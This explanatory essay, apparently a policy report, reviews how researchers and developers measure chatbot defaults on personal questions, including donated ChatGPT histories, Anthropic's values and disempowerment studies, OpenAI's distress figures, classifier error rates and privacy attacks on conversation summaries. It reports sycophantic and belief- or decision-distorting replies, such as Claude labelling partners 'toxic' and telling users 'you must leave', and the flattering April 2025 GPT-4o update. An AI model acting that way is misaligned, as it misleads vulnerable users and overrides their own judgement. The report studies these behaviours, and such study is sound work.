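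Whether a model should refer people to a doctor by default is a value judgment, and the study's criteria favor referral. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that a missing referral does the most harm where clinicians are hard to reach. Someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic might think a referral is least useful there, and prefer the best answer the model can give. The study measures how often ChatGPT omits the referral, but it can't establish which view is right.

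The study also compared versions of ChatGPT. In all four countries, the share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Newer models may refuse less often. They may also keep people talking longer, which gives each conversation more chances to contain a bad reply.

OpenAI Signals doesn't include data on ChatGPT's replies. Two researchers measured them using chat histories from 1,252 volunteers, and published their labels for each conversation so that others can check the analysis. The same histories could probably answer questions about ChatGPT's other defaults. If relationship guidance is about as common in them as Anthropic found on Claude, they contain around 1,400 such conversations. They also cover April 2025, so someone could look for the effects of that month's flattering GPT-4o update without OpenAI's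 help.

The donated conversations would be much less useful for estimating how common a situation is. The donors were people who do paid tasks online, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men. There were also few donors relative to the number of conversations. The 2,772 conversations used in the second round of scoring in Brazil came from only 107 people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their rates can't be read as estimates for whole countries.

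### Who donates

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports how many potential donors dropped out. Its donors came from an earlier study on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Of the 4,600 people who answered the screening questions, 2,884 had used ChatGPT often enough and for long enough to take part. Only 767 of those 2,884, or 27 percent, finished the study and handed over their histories.

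We don't know how the other 2,117 used ChatGPT. When the researchers later asked the 767 donors for a second set of records, 425 agreed, and they had used ChatGPT about as much as the donors who didn't agree. That is mildly reassuring, but everyone in the comparison had already donated once. Someone with a year of conversations about a violent partner may be the least likely to share them, particularly since a long history can reveal who wrote it even without a name.

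Donated histories are also incomplete. Of the 408 people in the final analysis, 76.5 percent used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect those conversations. If Dana planned lessons with ChatGPT and asked Claude about Marcus, a history donated from one service would omit her conversations on the other.

Eligibility rules push samples further towards heavy users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 300 people who each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) is much closer to the subject of defaults. It examines how people rely on AI for subjective personal questions, and concludes that people increasingly hand over beliefs, judgements and decisions to AI. But its 52 donors had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters, so the study can describe how such reliance develops but not how many people it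 affects.

Researchers with more money can buy access to a larger panel. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the chat histories of 2,626 people in the United States who had opted in through Measure Protocol, a company that pays people for their data. The histories contained more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. To find replies that people struggled with, the researchers looked for users who repeated a request or asked what the model meant. This is a more concrete sign of trouble than a guess about whether someone sounds satisfied. A similar measure could count how often people repeat a question after the model declines to take a side. Even this panel was lopsided, with about 40,400 health conversations from ChatGPT and only 1,185 from Gemini.

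*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) is a small study, based on the conversation histories of 36 undergraduates who received up to $20 each. This is an inexpensive way to collect a year of someone's conversations, but students at one university are too small and narrow a sample to justify a national rule.

Donation needs less permission from the developer than Anthropic's pilot did, but most of these studies still rely on an export feature that the company built and could make harder to use. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used that right to get their histories. The right belongs to the user, so a researcher can't use it to demand records from the company.

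*Beyond Red Teaming*, a 2023 paper from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, asks AI companies to make it easier for users to donate their chats, arguing that every extra step loses participants and makes the sample worse. Researchers can avoid asking people to export their chats by having them install a browser extension that records the chats, but extensions are expensive to build, barely work on phones and may expose the researcher to legal threats. If the paper is right about extra steps, the best donated samples would need some help from the developer.

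### Sending test questions

A tester doesn't need anyone's chat history. The legislator could send Dana's question to ten companies' models in one afternoon and compare the answers. Developers' reports are hard to compare, and the great majority of donated data comes from ChatGPT, so she couldn't make the same comparison with either.

Test questions can also isolate a cause. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study of over 1.7 million model outputs in which researchers kept the medical facts the same and changed only the patient's identity. The models' recommendations for tests and referrals changed as a result. Real conversations seldom allow such a clean comparison, because a rich man and a poor woman will usually also ask different things. A tester could likewise swap Dana and Marcus and see whether the advice to leave changes.

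Test results are harder to connect to what happens in use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite another test, in which ChatGPT Health treated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That alarming result is enough to show that something needs fixing. But the researchers chose the emergencies, so we can't tell from it how many people describe an emergency to ChatGPT in a typical week, or how many call an ambulance whatever it tells them.

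People also often don't put everything into one message. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) looked for details such as a budget, a requirement or a correction in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection in which many participants were asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. In 50.3 percent of the commercial conversations and 44.8 percent of those in PRISM, at least one kind of detail appeared in an earlier message but not in the last one. If a tester sent only Dana's complaint that she hadn't asked for a list, the model would lack the context needed to interpret it. Tannenbaum, who works for the company Aiso, didn't test whether leaving out earlier messages changes a model's answers, and sometimes it presumably doesn't.

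Testers can solve part of this problem by adapting the method OpenAI tried on WildChat and having several models continue donated or public chats. This would give outsiders realistic questions and a way to compare companies, although the original users would never see or respond to the new replies.

### What happens after the chat

Outsiders have one advantage over developers in that they can ask donors about their lives. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 766 people donated 187,093 conversations and completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Of these people, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

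Mental health was the subject of 5.7 percent of the higher-scoring group's conversations with ChatGPT, compared with 3.1 percent of everyone else's. The group also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and sought emotional support about twice as often in the part of the data that the researchers checked for it. But ChatGPT suggested professional help to them only slightly more often, in 16.9 percent of their exchanges about health or mental health, compared with 16.0 percent for the others.

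A developer would struggle to see this pattern in its logs, because the logs don't record who is depressed. The researchers tried to predict people's scores from their language. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.591, which means that, given a random person from each group, it would rank the more depressed one higher 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A more powerful model might do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of users' mental health based only on chat logs, including OpenAI's.

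The study can't show that ChatGPT made anyone's depression better or worse. GPT-4o-mini labeled the conversations, and the researchers describe those labels as exploratory and unvalidated. People on Prolific might also have ChatGPT fill in the questionnaires. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues found that 68 percent of the workers they observed had used it on a study at least once, but that it contributed to only 1 percent of the studies those workers submitted.

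A few researchers have tried to find out what people do after a chat. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser extension that asked people to reflect on a chat straight away, and again when they later sent or received an email on a related subject. This comes close to asking Dana what she did after she closed the app. The trial lasted two weeks and had eight participants.

Outsiders can also run experiments. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned people to stop for two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in their browsers. Those who stopped for two weeks became about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the others. The difference remained two weeks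 after the experiment among the 442 people who answered the final survey. Stopping for longer had no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing.

The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they described their loneliness. The study also didn't include people unwilling to give up ChatGPT for $40 a week. Still, OpenAI's usual A/B tests record ratings and return visits, so someone who returned less often because she was seeing more of her friends would count against the version she had used.

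The experiment compared using AI with not using it, but a value-setter wants to compare one default with another. Researchers could adapt the design by giving each group an assistant with different standing instructions. But they would need far more than 625 people to find enough who were deciding whether to leave a partner, because only 3.2 percent of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

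## Whether aggregate reports can measure value-laden behaviour

OpenAI's and Anthropic's one-off studies of values and wellbeing give some idea of how well routinely published aggregate figures could describe a model's default behaviour. The studies' figures are only as accurate as the language models' classifications of the conversations.

### The values in Claude's replies

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) lists values that Claude's replies express. It uses a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans from 18 to 25 February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed conversations that mainly called for facts, such as the capital of France, leaving 308,210 (44 percent) that called for judgement about somebody's circumstances or preferences.

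A value here means any normative consideration that seems to guide a reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and labelled each value it found in one to four words. If a user complains that his job doesn't suit him and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". In Dana's conversation, the list of considerations might be labelled "autonomy", and the remark about Marcus reading her messages might be labelled "healthy boundaries". To protect users' privacy, the model recorded their values only when they stated them outright.

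The analysis produced 3,307 different values for Claude. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). These results are of little use to a legislator because values like professionalism are uncontroversial, and the labels don't show what Claude did when two values conflicted.

The less common values are more informative because they vary with the subject. To find out which values went with which tasks, Huang and colleagues calculated a statistic called the adjusted Pearson residual:

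r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

Here O is how often a value and a task occurred together, and E is how often they would have if they were unrelated. The value's overall share is p₁, and the task's is p₂. A residual above 4.33 counted as significant, a threshold that was high because the researchers were comparing thousands of values. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared unusually often in relationship advice. In discussions of controversial historical events, "historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55.

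A value can have a high residual for a topic and still be rare in conversations about that topic. Suppose that 3,000 of 300,000 conversations are about relationships, and that Claude expresses a certain value in 1,000 of the 300,000. We would expect 10 of those 1,000 to be about relationships. If 60 are, the residual is about 16, but the value appears in only 2 percent of relationship conversations. A legislator can learn from the residuals that Claude brings up healthy boundaries unusually often when people ask about their partners, but not whether it does so in most of those conversations.

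### Support, reframing and resistance

Another part of the study comes closer to describing default behaviour. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify how the replies in each conversation treated the values the user expressed.

| How Claude responded to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
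| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% | – |

Huang and colleagues discuss the shares in the middle column as though they covered only conversations in which users expressed values. The right-hand column is corrected to include only those conversations, in which Claude supported users' values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about 8 percent of the time.

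Even the measured share of conversations in which users express values depends on how the question is worded. This classifier, which was told to include values that users strongly implied, found values in 64.3 percent of conversations. The model that listed users' values had no such instruction and found them in 45.1 percent.

Strong resistance was disproportionately common when people seemed to want harmful, explicit or unethical content. Reframing, in which Claude acknowledges a concern but steers it somewhere else, was disproportionately common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Both the list that annoyed Dana and a reply that gently told her she was wrong might count as reframing. Similarly, the strong resistance category mixes refusal with disagreement, as Oxford's preliminary results do.

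Claude expressed the same value as the user in about 20 percent of supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, and in 1.2 percent of conversations with strong resistance. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Nobody could settle this from the labels, because it depends on whether the user's value deserved support in that situation.

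Comparisons between models could be especially useful to a value-setter, but the study shows that they can easily mislead. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5 percent of conversations, compared with 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people used Opus for different things, especially academic papers and creative writing. Within creative writing, the order reversed, with strong resistance in 7.9 percent of conversations for Opus, 9.4 percent for the main sample (mostly 3.5 Sonnet) and 10.5 percent for 3.7 Sonnet. A regulator who had only the overall rates would have called Opus the most resistant model, although much of the difference may have come from what its users asked for.

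Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8 percent of cases and the labels for the type of response in 90 percent. The first figure probably makes the method look better than it is. The reviewers saw the model's answers and reasoning and judged whether they were sensible, which is easier than producing the same labels independently. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

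Eighty conversations are too few to check the rarer responses, since at a rate of 3 percent only two or three would involve strong resistance. The reviewers did find one regular mistake: the classifier chose "strong support" too often when users asked for persuasive writing. Claude will write a stirring post about a political cause for someone who asks, but that is weak evidence of how it would treat the same opinion in conversation.

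### When users hand over the decision

The study that comes closest to Dana's question is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 interactions on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025, and looked for three things that could leave people less in charge of their own lives:

- **Reality distortion**, where Claude could lead the user to believe something false;
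- **Value judgement distortion**, where the user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong;
- **Action distortion**, where the user has Claude make or carry out decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

The study mostly measures the potential for these, because a conversation seldom reveals a user's values or what they did afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out interactions with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 interactions as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. It also rated four conditions that might make people easier to influence, including vulnerability and emotional attachment to Claude.

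Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of interactions, or about 1,140 in the sample. The other two kinds each occurred in 0.01 to 0.1 percent. About one in 300 interactions showed signs of severe vulnerability. At least one of the three distortions was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those on health, and less than 1 percent of those on software.

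Sharma and colleagues also published descriptions of groups of conversations. In one group, people asked about their partners repeatedly, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "gaslighting", told users "you must leave", and seldom asked what they wanted from a relationship. A legislator can conclude from this that Claude sometimes takes sides firmly.

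She can't read the 8 percent as the share of people Claude told to leave, because it also includes people who had Claude write their messages to a date and people whom Claude confidently told what a silent boyfriend was thinking. It may also leave out someone whom Claude advised just once, and in measured terms, to leave.

The rating instructions also reflect a view about good advice. They class helping users work out their own values as harmless, and users' reliance on Claude's verdicts as a problem. A counsellor for abused women might want to count the opposite mistake, in which Claude keeps asking a frightened woman what matters to her instead of giving her advice. Sharma and colleagues write that safety should come first in a crisis, but they don't measure how often Claude was too reluctant to give advice.

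### What happened to those users, and how they rated Claude

The study also looked for signs that a distortion had actually affected someone. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude wrote, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Opus 4.5 found signs of an actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of interactions and an actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since many people will never return to the chat to report a regret, and others won't realise that anything went wrong.

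To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values were rated well below average, perhaps because those signs often included regret.

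This is useful evidence against treating ratings as a measure of good advice, and it fits what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. It doesn't show that users preferred the distorting replies to better ones, because they never saw an alternative. The ratings also applied to whole conversations rather than single replies.

In the same ratings data, the potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before and may have contributed, but the rise took several months, and users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer reasons to complain about failed tasks, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues found that the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects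 can't explain the whole increase. They don't attribute it to any single cause.

### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

A classifier that is right nearly all the time can still give a badly wrong rate for something rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains the behaviour a developer wants to count, and the classifier catches 90 percent of these conversations but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it will correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 999,000 conversations. The developer will report 10,890 cases, or about 1.1 percent, which is about eleven times the true rate.

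The general formula is:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true rate, s is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. With the same classifier, the results for different true rates would be:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged conversations that are real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.04% | 4% |
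| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 25% | 23.25% | 97% |

Common behaviour is therefore much easier to measure. A few false alarms would hardly change Anthropic's figure of 25 percent for sycophancy in relationship guidance, though the figure could be wrong for other reasons.

False alarms can also hide improvements. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to reduce a harmful kind of reply, and the developer cuts the true rate of such replies from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The measured rate falls only from 1.09 to 1.04 percent, so the regulator concludes that the order achieved almost nothing.

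A developer that knew how often its classifier made each mistake could correct the result by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by s − f. But it would need to know f very precisely. If f were 1.05 percent and the developer assumed it was 1 percent, the developer would estimate a true rate of 0.16 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 ordinary conversations with reliable human labels.

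It would be far cheaper to read a few hundred of the flagged conversations and see how many are real. In the example, about 8 percent would be, and the developer would know at once that the headline figure was much too high. It would still need another check for cases the classifier missed. Privacy rules get in the way of both, since nobody read the conversations in the main sample of *Who's in Charge?*

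The example exaggerates the danger for that study. The whole process rated only 0.076 percent of interactions as severe reality distortion, so even if every one of those ratings was wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.076 percent. Screening probably helped, because Opus 4.5 never saw most of the conversations it might have misjudged. But if Opus 4.5 wrongly gave a severe rating to 0.5 percent of the 110,233 interactions it did see, about half of the 1,140 reported cases would be false.

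The published checks can't rule this out. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched 74 percent of these ratings exactly and was within one level on 96 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, which was sensible for testing whether Opus 4.5 could recognise serious cases but reveals little about false alarms in ordinary conversations.

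Errors in the other direction are also likely. In a separate test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening step discarded 11.7 percent of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise. A legislator could reasonably conclude that severe cases are a small share of use and much more likely in personal conversations than in technical ones, but she would have weaker grounds for basing a rule on the 0.076 percent figure.

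### OpenAI's figures on people in distress

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in October 2025, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Along with the 0.07 percent figure for possible psychosis or mania, it estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups may overlap. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method could change the numbers a lot. The choice of unit also affects how alarming the figures sound, since possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01 percent of messages but among 0.07 percent of users.

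OpenAI also estimated that, in real use, an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of ChatGPT replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 percent in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80 percent in conversations about emotional reliance. These are relative changes, and OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a reader can't tell whether half of the earlier replies fell short or one in a hundred.

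Clinicians also found that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies. If half of the replies were undesirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. That is respectable for such a hard judgement, but the clinicians still disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies. A classifier could therefore match the majority's judgement on every reply and still apply a standard that many clinicians reject.

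A value-setter could conclude that the new model probably does better by OpenAI's standards and in the opinion of many clinicians. The figures don't show whether the people in those conversations were better off.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

In both Anthropic studies, Claude models judged conversations with Claude. Huang and colleagues suggest that this might improve accuracy, because Claude may recognise the principles behind its own replies. They also acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour, because its training strongly emphasises helpfulness.

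This could be a serious problem for anyone judging defaults. Suppose Anthropic has trained Claude to treat a balanced list as the most respectful answer to Dana. A judge with the same training will probably rate the list as respectful, even if most women in Dana's position would find it evasive. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake every time.

A judge can also respond to how advice sounds and overlook what it recommends. Sharma and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on invented conversations, asking it whether replies encouraged people to hand over their judgement. It sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply added something like "but you know best". A developer that trained a model to score well on this measure might get one that tells people what to do just as often but adds a polite disclaimer.

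Other mistakes are easier to see. Opus 4.5 was supposed to flag conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority. Many of those it flagged did show users calling Claude "Master", but in another large group, users had demanded that Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues noticed this from the descriptions of the groups, so publishing descriptions with the totals can help readers find errors without seeing any conversations.

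Replacing the judge can also change the results. On the 350 test ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human's rating exactly 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than Opus 4.5, but was within one level 90 percent of the time, less often than Opus 4.5. If a developer changed its judge between two quarterly reports, readers could mistake the effect for a change in the assistant's behaviour.

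Using judges from several developers would make Claude's own biases easier to detect, though models with similar training might share some of them. Both studies published their full instructions, so outsiders can already run them on WildChat or donated chat histories with another company's model as the judge. If that model and Claude disagreed about who had handed over a decision, people with different views on relationship advice could read those conversations and explain why.

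### Who is behind an average

Another check is to ask users about themselves. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this as part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They also wrote 25 classifiers for signs of emotional use. Some covered the user, such as loneliness or seeking support, and others covered ChatGPT, such as using a pet name or asking a personal question. The researchers ran the classifiers automatically on more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the text.

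The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature. In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short survey. About 400 of them had most of their conversations in English, the only language the classifiers covered. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend tended to have more conversations with signs of emotional use.

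This is better evidence than agreement between two judges reading the same transcript, because the survey answers came from the users themselves. It's still limited, since users chose whether to respond. Phang and colleagues otherwise tested their classifiers only on a small set of internal examples.

The study's most useful finding for a value-setter is that emotional use was spread unevenly. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide this. If nine users in ten showed signs of dependence in 1 percent of conversations and the tenth did so in 40 percent, the average would be about 5 percent, and a legislator might think that every user was slightly dependent.

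Publishing the distribution across users would avoid that mistake, but it requires linking each user's conversations. Anthropic examined each conversation separately in *Who's in Charge?*, so it couldn't tell whether the severe cases involved a thousand people or a much smaller number who kept coming back. OpenAI's team followed its power users over time and found that signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most of them, but kept increasing for a small group. The team couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something in those people's lives had caused the increase.

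### The randomised trial

The same team ran an experiment to investigate causes. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the experiment. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a voice with a warm and engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant and professional one. Each was also randomly assigned personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups of about 109. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use.

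The two voices had different standing instructions, so this part of the trial compared two possible defaults. The engaging voice showed more emotional cues than the neutral one, but users didn't clearly respond with more of their own. A developer can evidently change how its model behaves without changing users' reactions in ways the classifiers can detect.

The trial also shows that the platform data could have misled readers into thinking voice makes ChatGPT more emotional. When people were randomly assigned to text or voice, ChatGPT's own replies showed more emotional cues in text than in either voice. In an earlier sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, however, most of the classifiers were 3 to 10 times as likely to find emotional cues in voice as in text. Part of that difference probably came from who chose to talk aloud and what they wanted to talk about.

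The results for wellbeing are harder to interpret. On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show whether these changes would have happened without it. Participants who used it more were lonelier and socialised less, but nobody assigned them to use it more, and lonely people may have had more time to chat.

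After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues found that both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text was. Among heavy users, though, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use. These results are less secure than an unadjusted comparison of randomised groups, because the voice may have affected how long people used ChatGPT. If a warm voice harmed people mainly by making them use it for longer, adjusting for time would hide some of the harm.

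These results give little clear guidance to someone choosing between the two voices. The trial was also small for this purpose, with about 330 users per voice across all topics. That is enough to reliably detect a difference in loneliness of around 0.2 standard deviations, but the experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks found an effect about half that size, and the difference between two personalities may be even smaller.

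OpenAI has enough users to run a much larger trial, but Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. An experiment on Dana's question would need the same safeguards. A developer could give half of the people who ask it a list of considerations and the other half a direct opinion, then follow up a few months later. But it would need their informed consent first, and some of those with the most at stake would probably decline.

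## Whether reports can be both private and detailed

A report on break-ups would be more useful if it separated teenagers from adults, or people who mention violence from people who don't. But each division makes the groups smaller, which makes it easier for readers to learn something about one person. Dana, who teaches in a village of a hundred people, is at more risk from a detailed report than from a vague one, though a vague report may leave out users like her.

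### Chats without names

The simplest protection is to delete names, addresses and other identifying details. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much someone could still learn about users. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each user's age, gender and country. The language model Llama 3.3 70B classified 34.5 percent of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. The typical user had revealed some by 14 percent of the way through their history.

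The researchers then had Llama filter out messages in which people directly described themselves, and asked it to guess the age, gender and country of 1,057 users from their remaining messages. They scored its guesses with F1, a measure that combines how often the guesses for a group were right with what share of the group's members the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| What Llama had to guess | F1 for always giving the most common answer | F1 for Llama |
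|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When Llama settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5 percent of the history.

The score for country is less surprising than it looks, because language can reveal where someone is from. Brazilians, for example, mostly write in Portuguese. The filter targeted statements about age, gender, family roles, religion and ethnicity. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers also deleted place names, so some messages may still have named a city such as Lagos. The score for gender is better evidence that people reveal personal details indirectly, because the filter did target statements about gender.

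A chat history can reveal who its user is even after names are deleted. Knowing that the user is a Nigerian man isn't enough to identify him, but someone who suspects that the history belongs to a particular colleague needs only a few matching details, and a year of conversations may contain dozens. This is mainly a problem for donated histories and public collections such as WildChat. Aggregate reports don't publish anyone's history, but they are based on the same kind of text, so deleting names can't be their only protection.

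Llama's guesses can threaten some people's privacy, but they are too inaccurate for a fair comparison between groups. Llama associated technical skill with men and with the West. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A developer who used guesses like these to compare how a default affects women and men would count many female programmers as men.

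### Protections that rest on testing

Clio relies partly on instructing a model to leave out private details. Nobody can prove that a language model will follow its instructions every time, so the evidence that such systems protect privacy comes from people who try to make them reveal those details.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests whether summaries of conversations reveal secrets planted in them. Mehta generated 3,000 conversations and set the software to plant made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings at a rate of 60 percent. The software then grouped the conversations by topic and summarised each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted secrets, 50 had summaries that revealed at least one. When Mehta withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier, the summaries revealed no planted secrets.

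The deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted secrets, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems. Mehta acknowledges that such rules would miss a description like "the only maths teacher in the village". The test mostly supports the narrower conclusion that published reports shouldn't quote users. Clio's summaries paraphrase, so the 50 out of 52 figure isn't an estimate of how often Clio leaks.

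The protections also reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The missing groups held only about 7 percent of the planted secrets, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. But they made up two-fifths of the groups, and a value-setter might have wanted to know about some of them.

Anthropic arranged a more realistic test of the results from its pilot with outside researchers. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the groups it was about to publish, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to find out something about a user. It also gave the lab a list of harms it wanted to prevent, which included linking a named person to a conversation, inferring someone's illness, learning something sensitive about the members of a small congregation, and exposing a company's plans.

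The lab didn't identify any users or find any of these harms. It did link one group of conversations, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project, because the group's description still contained some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

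This is good evidence that the released data was fairly safe, though Anthropic's staff had already read every description and removed some. One lab's failure over two weeks can't rule out a better attack later. The testers also used only the data Anthropic published and didn't try to influence what went into it.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that missing possibility. They built their own copy of Clio and added invented conversations about illnesses to real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant conversations among those the system analysed. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could confidently name the target's disease in 17 of 100 cases, and was right in all 17. Someone guessing from the known facts alone would have been right in about a quarter of those cases. In a related test, the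 attacker extracted a disease from 163 descriptions, and Clio's last automated protection, a model acting as privacy auditor, flagged none of them.

Anthropic thinks an attack using planted conversations is possible but impractical. It doesn't announce which weeks a study covered until the study is over, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a huge number of others and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the study's details in advance, and that attackers already send conversations to Claude in bulk.

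Their own results partly support Anthropic. In a test where the attacker knew five of a target's symptoms, the share of targets exposed with Claude models fell from 26 percent when the dataset held 1,000 conversations to 2 percent when it held 100,000. Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations per study, so the risk to any one user was probably very small. But some targets were exposed even in the larger dataset, and a low average risk does not lessen the harm to a person whose illness becomes public.

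### A guarantee with a proof

*Differential privacy* doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will try. It limits how much any single record can affect what a company publishes.

Imagine two sets of records, x and x′, that are identical except that one includes Dana's conversation. Let M be the procedure that turns records into a report, with some randomness built in, and let E be any set of possible reports. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E:

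Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

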